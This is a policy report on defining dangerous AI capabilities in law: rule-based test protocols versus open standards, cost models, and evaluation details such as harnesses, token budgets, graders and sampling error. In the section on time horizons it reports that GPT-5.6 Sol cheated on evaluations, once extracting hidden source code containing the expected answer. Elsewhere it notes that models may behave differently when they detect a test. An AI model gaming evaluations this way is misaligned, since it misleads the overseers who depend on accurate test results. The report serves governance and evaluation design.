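# Defining dangerous AI capabilities in law by a named test or by an open standard

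## What a capability trigger is, and the choice between a rule and a standard

Several governments have begun to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the large general-purpose systems that can write software, explain chemistry or carry out tasks with many steps. Most uses of these models are harmless, but legislators worry about a few abilities that would help someone who intends harm, such as giving an amateur usable help with a biological weapon or finding and exploiting weaknesses in the computers that run a power grid. Researchers call these dangerous capabilities. Hardly anyone proposes to restrict every model, so a law must identify the dangerous ones in terms that a developer can apply to its own product and a regulator can defend in court.

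Those words are the law's trigger, the condition that brings a restriction or a duty into force. Legislators can write a trigger in two basic ways. They can use a named protocol, which is a test with specified tasks, settings, scoring and cut-off, so that a model falls under the law when it reaches the cut-off. Or they can use an open standard, which is general wording such as "known to be dangerous" that a regulator, a court or an auditor applies by judgement on all the evidence. "Standard" here has its legal meaning, not its engineering one.

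A vague trigger can harm both companies and the public. The Institute for Law & AI describes these harms in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper published soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. A company that cannot tell whether a law covers it may do more than the law requires out of caution, or unintentionally do too little and face punishment. The public gets less protection and pays for more enforcement and more lawsuits over the law's scope.

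### Five elements

A trigger often fits in one sentence, but its drafter must settle which models it covers, what property of a model the legislature fears, what counts as evidence of that property, who decides whether the evidence is enough, and what follows if it is.

This report uses an invented example throughout. A legislature is concerned about models that help an untrained person produce a virus on an official list of dangerous pathogens. It wants to give developers a duty not to offer such a model to the public until the regulator has accepted its safeguards. Under a protocol clause, the duty applies to any model that "scores at least 60% on the 100 tasks of Protocol P, version 1". Under a knowledge clause, it applies to any model that "is known, or should be known, to give such help".

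| Element | Protocol clause | Knowledge clause |
|---|---|---|
| Model covered | Any general-purpose model that a developer plans to release | The same |
| Property feared | Help to an untrained person in producing a listed virus | The same |
| Evidence that counts | One score on Protocol P, version 1 | Everything relevant: test scores, expert opinion, trials with volunteers, reports of misuse, the developer's own internal messages |
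| Who decides | Whoever runs the test; the regulator checks that the run followed the protocol | The regulator, and a court on appeal |
| What follows | No public release until the regulator accepts the safeguards | The same |

The clauses differ only in the rows on evidence and on the decision-maker, and that is enough to make them behave quite differently. In the protocol clause the feared property has dropped out of the operative words. A model that scores 61% and proves useless at a laboratory bench falls under the duty. A model that scores 58% and has already coached a novice to success does not. (A score on 100 tasks also carries sampling error, so the same model might land on either side of 60% in two runs.)

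The knowledge clause addresses the feared property directly, but it is hard to prove that a model has that property. A library textbook also "helps" an untrained person, so a regulator has to ask how much more the person achieves with the model than with other available means, a difference specialists call uplift. The regulator must then decide how much uplift counts as "such help", and what a developer who had not investigated thoroughly "should" have known.

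The remaining elements deserve as much care, because they affect which mistakes a drafter can risk. A heavier consequence, for example, requires stronger evidence. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, attached reporting duties to its definition of a dangerous model, so a company caught by mistake would have filed some paperwork. Under the virus duty, that company loses a product launch, and its lawyers will fight over the 61st task.

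### Compute, capability and risk

Legislators can place a threshold at different distances from the harm they fear. A compute threshold is the furthest away. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models with "systemic risk", and Executive Order 14110 used 10^26. Developers can estimate the number before training begins, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as easy to measure, monitor and verify. But Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. When engineers find ways to get the same ability from less compute, capable models fall below the threshold.

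A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. The protocol clause and the knowledge clause are both capability thresholds, one in figures and one in words. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained, so a capability threshold can govern release much more easily than training. Schuett and colleagues say drafters must ensure that developers can tell whether a law applies to them before they have to comply. Capabilities can appear in training without anyone having planned or predicted them, so a duty that begins before training cannot sensibly depend on them. The virus duty meets the requirement because it begins at release. If the legislature had wanted armed guards at the data centre from the first day of training, it would have needed a compute figure or something else knowable in advance.

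A risk threshold is the closest to the harm, because it directly limits the harm's likelihood and severity. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

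An AI equivalent might cap the increase in the yearly probability that someone acquires a biological weapon. This is the right thing to cap in principle, but as Koessler and colleagues concede, estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, and a company whose product depends on a low estimate has a reason to produce one. They therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out models that merit a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures. Risk thresholds only help decide where to set the capability threshold.

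The steps in that background job show what the 60% in the protocol clause ought to mean. Someone first decides how large an increase in risk is tolerable. Analysts then map how a model's answers could lead to the release of a virus, including who would try, at which stage amateurs now fail, and how much a model would have to help at that stage to change the outcome. From this map they work out the level of capability at which risk would exceed the tolerable limit, and that level becomes the cut-off. A drafter who picks 60% because it is a round number skips these steps and unknowingly decides how much risk the public will bear. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that decision, and they want companies to experiment with it in the meantime.

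Drafters could also restrict models because regulators don't yet understand them, rather than because they are dangerous. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this an epistemic element and finds a precedent in American chemicals law. The Toxic Substances Control Act bars companies from making a "new chemical substance" without a licence. A substance counts as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of those that companies make or have made in the country. A similar AI law would restrict a model until regulators understood it. The knowledge clause, "known to give such help", exempts a dangerous model that nobody has examined, unless a court finds that the developer should have examined it. An epistemic trigger would cover that model, along with many harmless ones.

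### Evaluations, benchmarks and elicitation

Capability thresholds depend on testing, and testing terms recur in the laws and the debate about them. An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a model can do, such as having experts question it for a week or comparing how far volunteers get with and without it. A benchmark is a narrower kind of test, a standardised set of tasks or questions that anyone can run again on the next model. Protocol P is built around a benchmark. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls it notoriously difficult to create benchmarks that accurately measure the varied abilities of general-purpose models, whereas a developer can count training operations to a high degree of certainty.

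Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. They may rewrite the prompts, give the model a search engine or a calculator, train it a little further on similar problems, or let it try each task several times. These choices can decide the legal outcome. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model scores 45% on Protocol P when testers ask each question once and give it no tools, and 65% when they add a search tool and keep the best of ten attempts. The clause as drafted does not determine whether the duty applies to this model, because "scores at least 60%" does not specify how much elicitation testers must use. Although the clause looks like a rule, someone still has to decide part of its content.

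### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long described the choice between the two clauses as one between a rule and a standard. A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts on it, while a regulator or judge gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody has done.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts a dispute over electric motors in which a federal agency turned the word "small" from a standard into a rule. Congress had passed an energy law covering the "small electric motor" but had not defined the term precisely enough to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a motor as small if its output was between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower is not small, and in 2011 a federal court upheld the department's definition.

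The court relied on Chevron deference, a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in 2024. An agency can still define a term if Congress has expressly given it that job, but otherwise judges may well decide for themselves which reading is more faithful to the statute. So if Congress enacted the knowledge clause and an agency then announced that "such help" means 60% on Protocol P, the announcement would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress had expressly authorised the agency to define the term.

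Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, has argued for decades that the choice between a rule and a standard is separate from the choice of how detailed a law should be. His *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) distinguishes a law's precision, meaning how finely it separates one kind of conduct from another, from its timing, meaning whether the legislature settles the detail when it makes the law or a court settles it later. A rule can be very simple (any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations) or very elaborate (100 tasks, weighted by difficulty, with separate cut-offs for planning and troubleshooting). Courts can likewise apply a standard carelessly or painstakingly.

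Critics often complain that fixed tests cover models that aren't dangerous and miss some that are. If their complaint is that a test is too crude, drafters can make it more detailed, though the added detail has drawbacks. But more detail can't answer a complaint about timing, because version 1 of Protocol P can contain only what its drafters knew when they wrote it.

### Kaplow's argument as a sum

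*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines when it is worth paying to work out a law's details in advance, starting from who bears each cost. A rule is expensive to make because somebody must investigate the matter beforehand and cover situations that may never arise. A standard is cheap to make but expensive to use, because every company must pay advisers to predict how it will apply and every enforcer must work out the answer afresh. The cost of making a law is incurred once, while the cost of using it recurs with each case, so the choice depends heavily on how many cases there will be.

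Write D for the extra cost of drafting the rule, s for the amount that the rule saves in each case, and N for the number of cases. The rule is the cheaper choice when

N × s > D, or equivalently N > D ÷ s.

In an invented example for the virus duty, Protocol P costs $20 million more to draft than the knowledge clause, because virologists must write the tasks and researchers must run trials to learn how scores relate to what people can do in a laboratory. The protocol then saves $1 million per case, mostly in fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, so it breaks even at 20 cases. The regulator should commission it if 200 models will come under the duty, but the knowledge clause is cheaper if only six will.

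This sum assumes that both clauses reach the right answer equally often, and they may not. A trigger can produce a false negative, a dangerous model that it misses, or a false positive, a harmless model that it catches. Let e stand for the expected cost of error in one case: the chance of a false negative times its cost, plus the chance of a false positive times its cost. The condition becomes

N × (s + e(standard) − e(rule)) > D.

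Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs society $200 million on average and that wrongly holding back a harmless one costs $10 million (both figures again invented). If the protocol clause misses one more dangerous model per hundred cases than the knowledge clause does, the extra error costs 1% of $200 million, or $2 million a case, which is twice what the rule saves. The bracket is then negative, so each further case adds to the rule's net loss. If instead the knowledge clause misses one more per hundred, because the regulator's staff are outmatched or a judge misreads the evidence, the rule is worth $3 million a case and repays its drafting cost by the seventh. False positives matter less at these figures. The protocol would have to catch ten extra harmless models per hundred cases to use up the saving of $1 million a case.

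### Few cases, high stakes, fast change

This argument is hard to apply to frontier AI, the usual name for the most advanced general-purpose models. On the simplest reading, rules suit frontier AI poorly because there are so few cases. A handful of companies build these models, and each releases a few a year. If the regulator reviewed five models a year, Protocol P would take four years to pay for itself.

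Protocol P might not stay useful for four years. N in the formula is the number of cases that arise before the rule becomes outdated, and technical definitions can become outdated quickly. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many million theoretical operations they could perform each second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and the measure itself eventually lost its meaning, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. If Protocol P stayed useful for eighteen months, it would cover seven or eight models and recover less than half of its cost.

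Two considerations favor a rule. First, the figure of five models a year is a count of regulatory decisions, while Kaplow's argument concerns everyone who needs to know what the law requires, including people who never deal with a regulator. Kaplow stresses that people are more likely to follow rules set in advance than standards whose content is settled only after they have acted. A developer can run Protocol P on a half-trained model and on each adapted version, and can start work on safeguards while the score is still rising. Each of these uses of the law saves far less than $1 million, but there may be dozens for every model. Second, revision may be cheap. If version 2 reuses most of the tasks and costs $3 million, the savings from three cases cover it.

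The size of the stakes also makes the drafting cost almost irrelevant. If the harm is $10 billion, a modest figure for an epidemic, instead of $200 million, a difference in accuracy of one missed model in 10,000 cases is worth $1 million a case, which is the whole saving that the rule was meant to bring. Nobody can measure a difference that small between two ways of judging AI models, least of all from a few dozen examples. The formula is sound, but for catastrophic risks the choice depends on whether a fixed test or an official's judgement misses more of the dangerous models, and nobody knows which does. Most of the dispute over triggers is about that question, even where the parties argue about legal certainty and red tape.

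### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, propose that the choice between a rule and a standard should change over time. Their terms are slightly different. They call high-level requirements "principles" (AI systems should be safe and secure) and specific ones "rules". Their example of a rule is a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities according to a set protocol, which is close to Protocol P. They regard principles and rules as ends of a spectrum, and think the right point on it differs from one requirement to the next.

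They recommend that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles, and immediately write rules for the few matters that are ready for them. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply. Governments should urgently build up their own expertise, and the regime should probably become more rule-based as they do.

The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast. Many safety practices are still immature. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives do not match the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Finally, developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law demands. The proposal includes the caveat that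 anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

Several of the assumptions translate directly into the formula. Immature practices and shifting risks raise the cost of drafting a rule and make it go out of date sooner. The claim about what regulators do well implies that officials will make fewer errors when they assess a developer's work than when they try to specify it in advance. The argument depends most on this assumption, which is in tension with the one just before it. A regulator short of expertise and information has to judge whether safety work is adequate when the companies doing it know far more than it does and have interests that differ from the public's. Close oversight and fast recruitment are meant to fill that gap. A government that adopts the principles but never funds the oversight gets the weaknesses of a standard with little of the judgement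 that was supposed to justify it.

A company with a large legal department can probably handle uncertainty. But a broadly worded trigger may also cover a university group or a start-up that adapts somebody else's model, and these developers seem less able to handle uncertainty.

The case for principles is stronger for the duties a law imposes than for the trigger that brings them into force. A developer required to keep its model "secure" at least knows that the duty applies to it and can ask the regulator how to comply, whereas a developer facing a vague trigger does not know whether the law applies to it. Schuett and colleagues seem to accept this for the first stage of a regime. They describe compute thresholds as an initial filter, after which the developer must carry out an extensive risk assessment, and the result determines whether further requirements apply. Koessler and colleagues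 describe the same approach, but all three of them also worked on the Schuett paper, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. For the virus duty, a fixed number of training operations would determine which developers have to investigate their models, and something closer to the knowledge clause would determine what happens to a model after that.

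## What a named protocol must fix before its score can have legal effect

Protocol P has 100 tasks and a cut-off of 60%, but the clause that invokes it leaves nearly everything else about the test open. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that a measured rate of harmful behaviour depends on the model, the procedure used to elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. Testers can get a different rate from the same model by changing any of the other four.

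Under the virus duty, a low score lets the developer release its model at once, so its lawyers will interpret every gap in the text in the way that lowers the score, while a cautious regulator will favour the reading that raises it. The table lists what the clause or its annex must settle, and the argument each side could make if it doesn't.

| What the text must fix | What a developer could argue if it is open | What a regulator could argue |
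|---|---|---|
| Task version: which 100 tasks, and who may correct them | The regulator swapped in easier tasks | The developer struck out tasks as faulty because its model had passed them |
| Checkpoint: which saved copy of the model | The tested copy was an experiment and will never go on sale | The developer trained the model further after the test |
| Safeguards on or off | Customers only get the model with its refusals in place | Refusals hide an ability that a determined user could reach |
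| Harness: the software around the model | The regulator built special software that no customer has | The developer used software that wiped the model's memory |
| Tools | The search engine found the answer | Every real user has a search engine |
| Token and time budget | No amateur would pay for a run this long | Testers stopped while the score was still rising |
| Attempts, and which answer counts | The best of ten tries rewards luck | A real user can also try ten times |
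| Elicitation effort | Extra training gave the model an ability it lacks on release | Nobody made a serious effort |
| Grader | The grader passed answers too vague to use | The grader failed usable answers over their format |
| Treatment of cheating | A stolen answer is not a solved task | Stealing the answer took skill |
| Cut-off | An average of 59.6% is below 60% | 59.6% rounds to 60% |
| Margin of error | 61% could be luck | So could 58% |
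| Who tests, and with what access | The outside testers set the model up wrongly | The testers had four days and could not switch off the filters |

### The model under test

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and two checkpoints under the same product name can perform differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. A legal text that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would leave open which checkpoint's result counted.

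Safeguards raise a similar problem. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes a released model from a "pre-mitigation" one that refuses no request. Some developers train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same round, so they have no pre-mitigation version and must build a "helpful-only" model specially for the test. The virus duty needs such a model because its purpose is to make the regulator judge a developer's safeguards, and a test with safeguards on would count them before anyone had judged them. A model that can solve 70 of 100 tasks but refuses 30 of those 70 would score 40%, and the regulator would never examine whether its refusals hold up.

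### Two harnesses, two scores

The clearest recent measurement of how a harness affects a model's score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark unrelated to viruses. A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions it takes with the number human players needed. In September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

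ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Those two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Changing the effort setting affected Astra's score much more in the Standard harness, where it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than in the Provider Adapter, where it ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. If a law had set its cut-off at 80%, Astra would have scored below it at every effort setting in the Standard harness and above it at every setting in the Provider Adapter.

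OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness that July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI staff kept the reasoning and summarized the older material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

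Both sides have a reasonable case. ARC Prize wants a uniform interface so that it can compare companies, while OpenAI wants testers to run models the way customers do. But OpenAI was arguing for a higher score, and under the virus duty a developer would want a lower one. The same company might then defend the plain, neutral harness, and the regulator would make OpenAI's argument about real use. The regulator could also point out that, at maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the other run. Someone who meant harm would have no reason to choose the worse harness, so a danger trigger should probably use the higher of the two scores.

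A text that names no harness also makes false comparisons more likely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

### Time horizons and the treatment of cheating

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports a model's ability as a length of time, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays specialists to do a set of computing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a specialist, and finds the time at which that chance is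 50%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time at a task that takes a specialist two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter, and METR (2026), in a March analysis of its own method, gives the relation between the two:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, so a law that applied to models with "a time horizon of eight hours" would cover it at 50% reliability but not at 80%. The right level depends on the harm, because an intruder who can try again after each failure doesn't need a reliable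 model, but someone with only one chance does.

How an evaluator scores cheating can move a horizon even further. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to improve a result. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

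METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. A regulator bound to a single score could not have done that and would have needed a rule, written beforehand, for scoring attempts in which the model cheats. The right rule isn't obvious. A model that steals the answer to a virology question hasn't shown that it knows any virology, so Protocol P should mark the attempt as a failure. But in a test of hacking ability, breaking into the test environment is some evidence of the skill the legislature fears. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, which is another reason to fix the prompts in the annex.

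Every test also has an upper limit on what it can measure. The suite METR (2026) described in January has 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. None is longer than 30 hours, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nobody could use this suite to apply a legal threshold of "a 50% horizon of 40 hours".

When a model scores close to the ceiling, small choices by the analysts can change its result a lot. In METR's March analysis, leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of tasks on which the model did very well. Other reasonable choices of curve changed the same model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Earlier that month, METR had corrected a statistical error, which cut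 recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Such changes are routine for a research group, but if a horizon had legal effect, each one could change which models the law covered. The annex would therefore have to fix the formula as well as the tasks, and state what happens to past decisions after a correction.

### Budgets, attempts and effort

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and testers cap the number a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the institute raised the cap on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The upper figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI lists the longest task in that suite at 12 hours. Another model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the lengths of the suite's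 tasks. One of AISI's cyber ranges takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A generous token cap need not be expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit. At that price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. A cap of 10 million tokens would have hidden real ability, because about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 and 50 million tokens.

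Extra tokens don't help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow on five benchmarks unrelated to hacking. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many fields), but by 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medicine). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost nothing, because the models used the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution. AISI used to see the same in its own tests, but thinks that newer models, from about November 2025, make better use of long runs.

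A drafter could avoid picking a number by requiring testers to keep raising the token budget until the score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that measure, all ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the rule would also need an upper limit. A score still rising at that limit counts as a minimum, and the drafter has to specify whether a developer may rely on it.

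The number of attempts affects scores separately from the budget. Letting a model submit again after its first answer raised scores on all five of McFadyen's benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right and 9 when they did not. These figures credit a model with its best answer. When the researchers counted only its first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, and on HealthBench models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. This matters for Protocol P because an untrained person may be unable to tell which of ten suggestions is correct and has nobody to mark them. Scoring the best of ten therefore probably overstates the help that person would get, though a skilled user could pick out the right one.

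Elicitation effort as a whole is harder to quantify, because it includes the testers' skill and persistence. Developers have tried to tie it to the resources of likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety policy at 75% on this point. In the policy, the developer promised effort comparable to what likely attackers could manage and listed techniques such as further training and having several copies of the model work together, but didn't specify the attackers' assumed resources or how much computing power the further training would use. A statute with the same wording would include an open standard in its fixed test.

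*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a check called a positive control. Testers first apply their procedure to a reference model known to have the ability, and measure how often they find it. If testers working on the virus duty had such a model and their procedure brought out its ability only half the time, a low score from a new model would be weak evidence that it was harmless. The control can mislead if the new model detects the test and behaves differently.

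A legislature can't easily borrow its cut-off from published research either. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, finds that papers typically report what a model can do without describing how hard the researchers tried to elicit it. The meaning of a cut-off copied from such a paper would depend on unknown settings.

### Graders and testers

Unlike multiple-choice questions, a task such as "plan this procedure" takes judgement to mark, and testers increasingly give the marking to another AI model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had AI graders mark identical answers with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning made little difference to the average mark but made the graders more consistent. For one model, the standard deviation of marks for the same answer was 8.0% of full marks at low effort and 3.8% at high effort. Over 100 independently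 marked tasks, even the larger variation would give the average score a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. A lenient or harsh marking scheme shifts every mark in the same direction, so its effect doesn't average out. The annex therefore has to contain the marking scheme, which matters more than naming a particular grading model.

The scheme also needs someone with enough access to apply it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that outside testers need: access to the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, testers can only send requests and read answers. "Grey-box" access shows them some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access lets them see all of these and train the model further. Testers with only black-box access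 therefore can't carry out a protocol that requires extra training. Too little access mainly causes false negatives, but Charnock and colleagues argue that hurried testers can also overstate a danger because they have no time to repeat a surprising result.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues object that the code doesn't specify what kind of access any of these phrases requires. Evaluators also often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. If a law named METR's test but let the developer set the timetable, evaluators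 might not have time to finish it.

A tester also has to be free to report the result. OpenAI gave METR access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. It also warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. For the virus duty, the statute would have to give testers the right to report to the regulator even if their contract forbade it.

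### The luck of 100 tasks

Even with all of this settled, the score would vary by chance. A model's true rate, p, is its probability of solving any one of Protocol P's 100 tasks. If p is the same for every task and the tasks are independent, the number solved follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 100p and a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)), which is about 5 tasks when p is near 60%.

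A model with a true rate of 55% should not fall under the duty, but it scores 60 or more about 18% of the time. A model with a true rate of 65% should fall under it, but scores below 60 about 12% of the time. If the text doesn't state how many runs count, the developer can run the test three times and report the lowest score. The 65% model then avoids the duty if any run scores below 60, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.875³, or about 33%.

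A confidence rule changes these odds by assigning the burden of proof. Under one version, the developer must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 60%. The model then falls outside the legal definition only if it scores so low that a model with a true rate of exactly 60% would do that badly less than one time in twenty, which means 51 or lower. Under the reverse version, the regulator must show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 60%.

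| Rule | Lowest score that triggers the duty | 55% model caught | 65% model escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cut-off at 60% | 60 | 18% | 12% |
| Developer must show that the rate is below 60% | 52 | 76% | 0.3% |
| Regulator must show that the rate is above 60% | 69 | 0.3% | 77% |

Each of these rules reduces one kind of mistake by allowing more of the other, without making the test more accurate. The choice among them should depend on what each mistake costs. At the invented figures used earlier, $200 million for missing a dangerous model and $10 million for holding back a harmless one, the developer should bear the burden of proof. If the statute doesn't assign that burden, a court will have to, and it may well place it on whoever wants to impose a restriction.

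More tasks reduce both errors. With 400 independent tasks and a plain cut-off, the 55% model reaches 60% only about 2.5% of the time and the 65% model falls short about 1.6% of the time. But someone has to write the 300 extra tasks, and they add less evidence if they resemble the first 100. If the original tasks came in 20 families of five and a model always passed or failed every task in a family together, the test would contain only 20 independent results, and the standard deviation of its score would be 11 points instead of 5. METR accounts for this by giving each task in a large family less weight and resampling whole families when it calculates confidence intervals.

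The assumption of independence can also exaggerate the difference between repeated runs. Among METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If results under Protocol P followed the same pattern, three runs on the same tasks would give similar scores, and the 33% would overstate what a developer gains by reporting the lowest. Most of the luck would come from which tasks the drafters happened to write, and more runs would not remove it.

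A METR researcher thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it (METR 2026, a note on the limits of time horizons). A legal cut-off makes such differences matter, so the statute should include a confidence rule from the start.

### What the precision buys

The long annex gives advance notice, which matters most to a developer, but only if the developer can read it. A classified benchmark does not give that notice. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, told agencies to build one for hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" under a voluntary scheme for review before release. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.

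The administration finished the framework in August but kept it from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still found it unclear which models the framework covered. Even if the threshold is exact, a company can't plan around it without seeing it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts this with export controls, where the government has long published the limits, such as encryption key length, and kept only its assessment methods secret.

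A fixed protocol also makes it harder for a regulator to favour a well-connected developer by quietly giving it a gentler test. The ARC-AGI-3 results complicate this, because identical settings may suit one company's models better than another's. A drafter has to choose between using the same harness for every model and using the best available harness for each. The second option measures danger better, but it restores some of the discretion that the protocol was meant to remove.

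Once the test is over, the regulator can decide quickly, because it only has to compare the score with a cut-off and doesn't need to hold hearings on how amateurs learn virology. If the developer appeals, the court can check the run against the annex: the right checkpoint, safeguards off, 50 million tokens, the stated marking scheme. Judges don't need to be experts in biology to do this, because they only decide whether the testers followed the protocol. The legislature decided whether a score of 60% corresponds to any real danger when it adopted the cut-off.

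## Where test scores and real danger come apart

Suppose a model scores 64% on Protocol P, and the testers followed the annex exactly. The legislature was worried about an epidemic, but the regulator has only a percentage. To get from the score to the risk of an epidemic, someone must infer what the model is capable of, how much that capability would add to what an attacker could already do, and how much harm would result. Each inference depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the score alone.

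| Inference | What it claims in the virus example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Score to capability | The model can solve real problems like those in the test | The tasks resemble the real work, and the model neither saw the answers beforehand nor stole them |
| Capability to uplift | An untrained person achieves more with the model than without it | The person can ask the right questions, spot bad answers and carry out good ones, and has no equally good help elsewhere |
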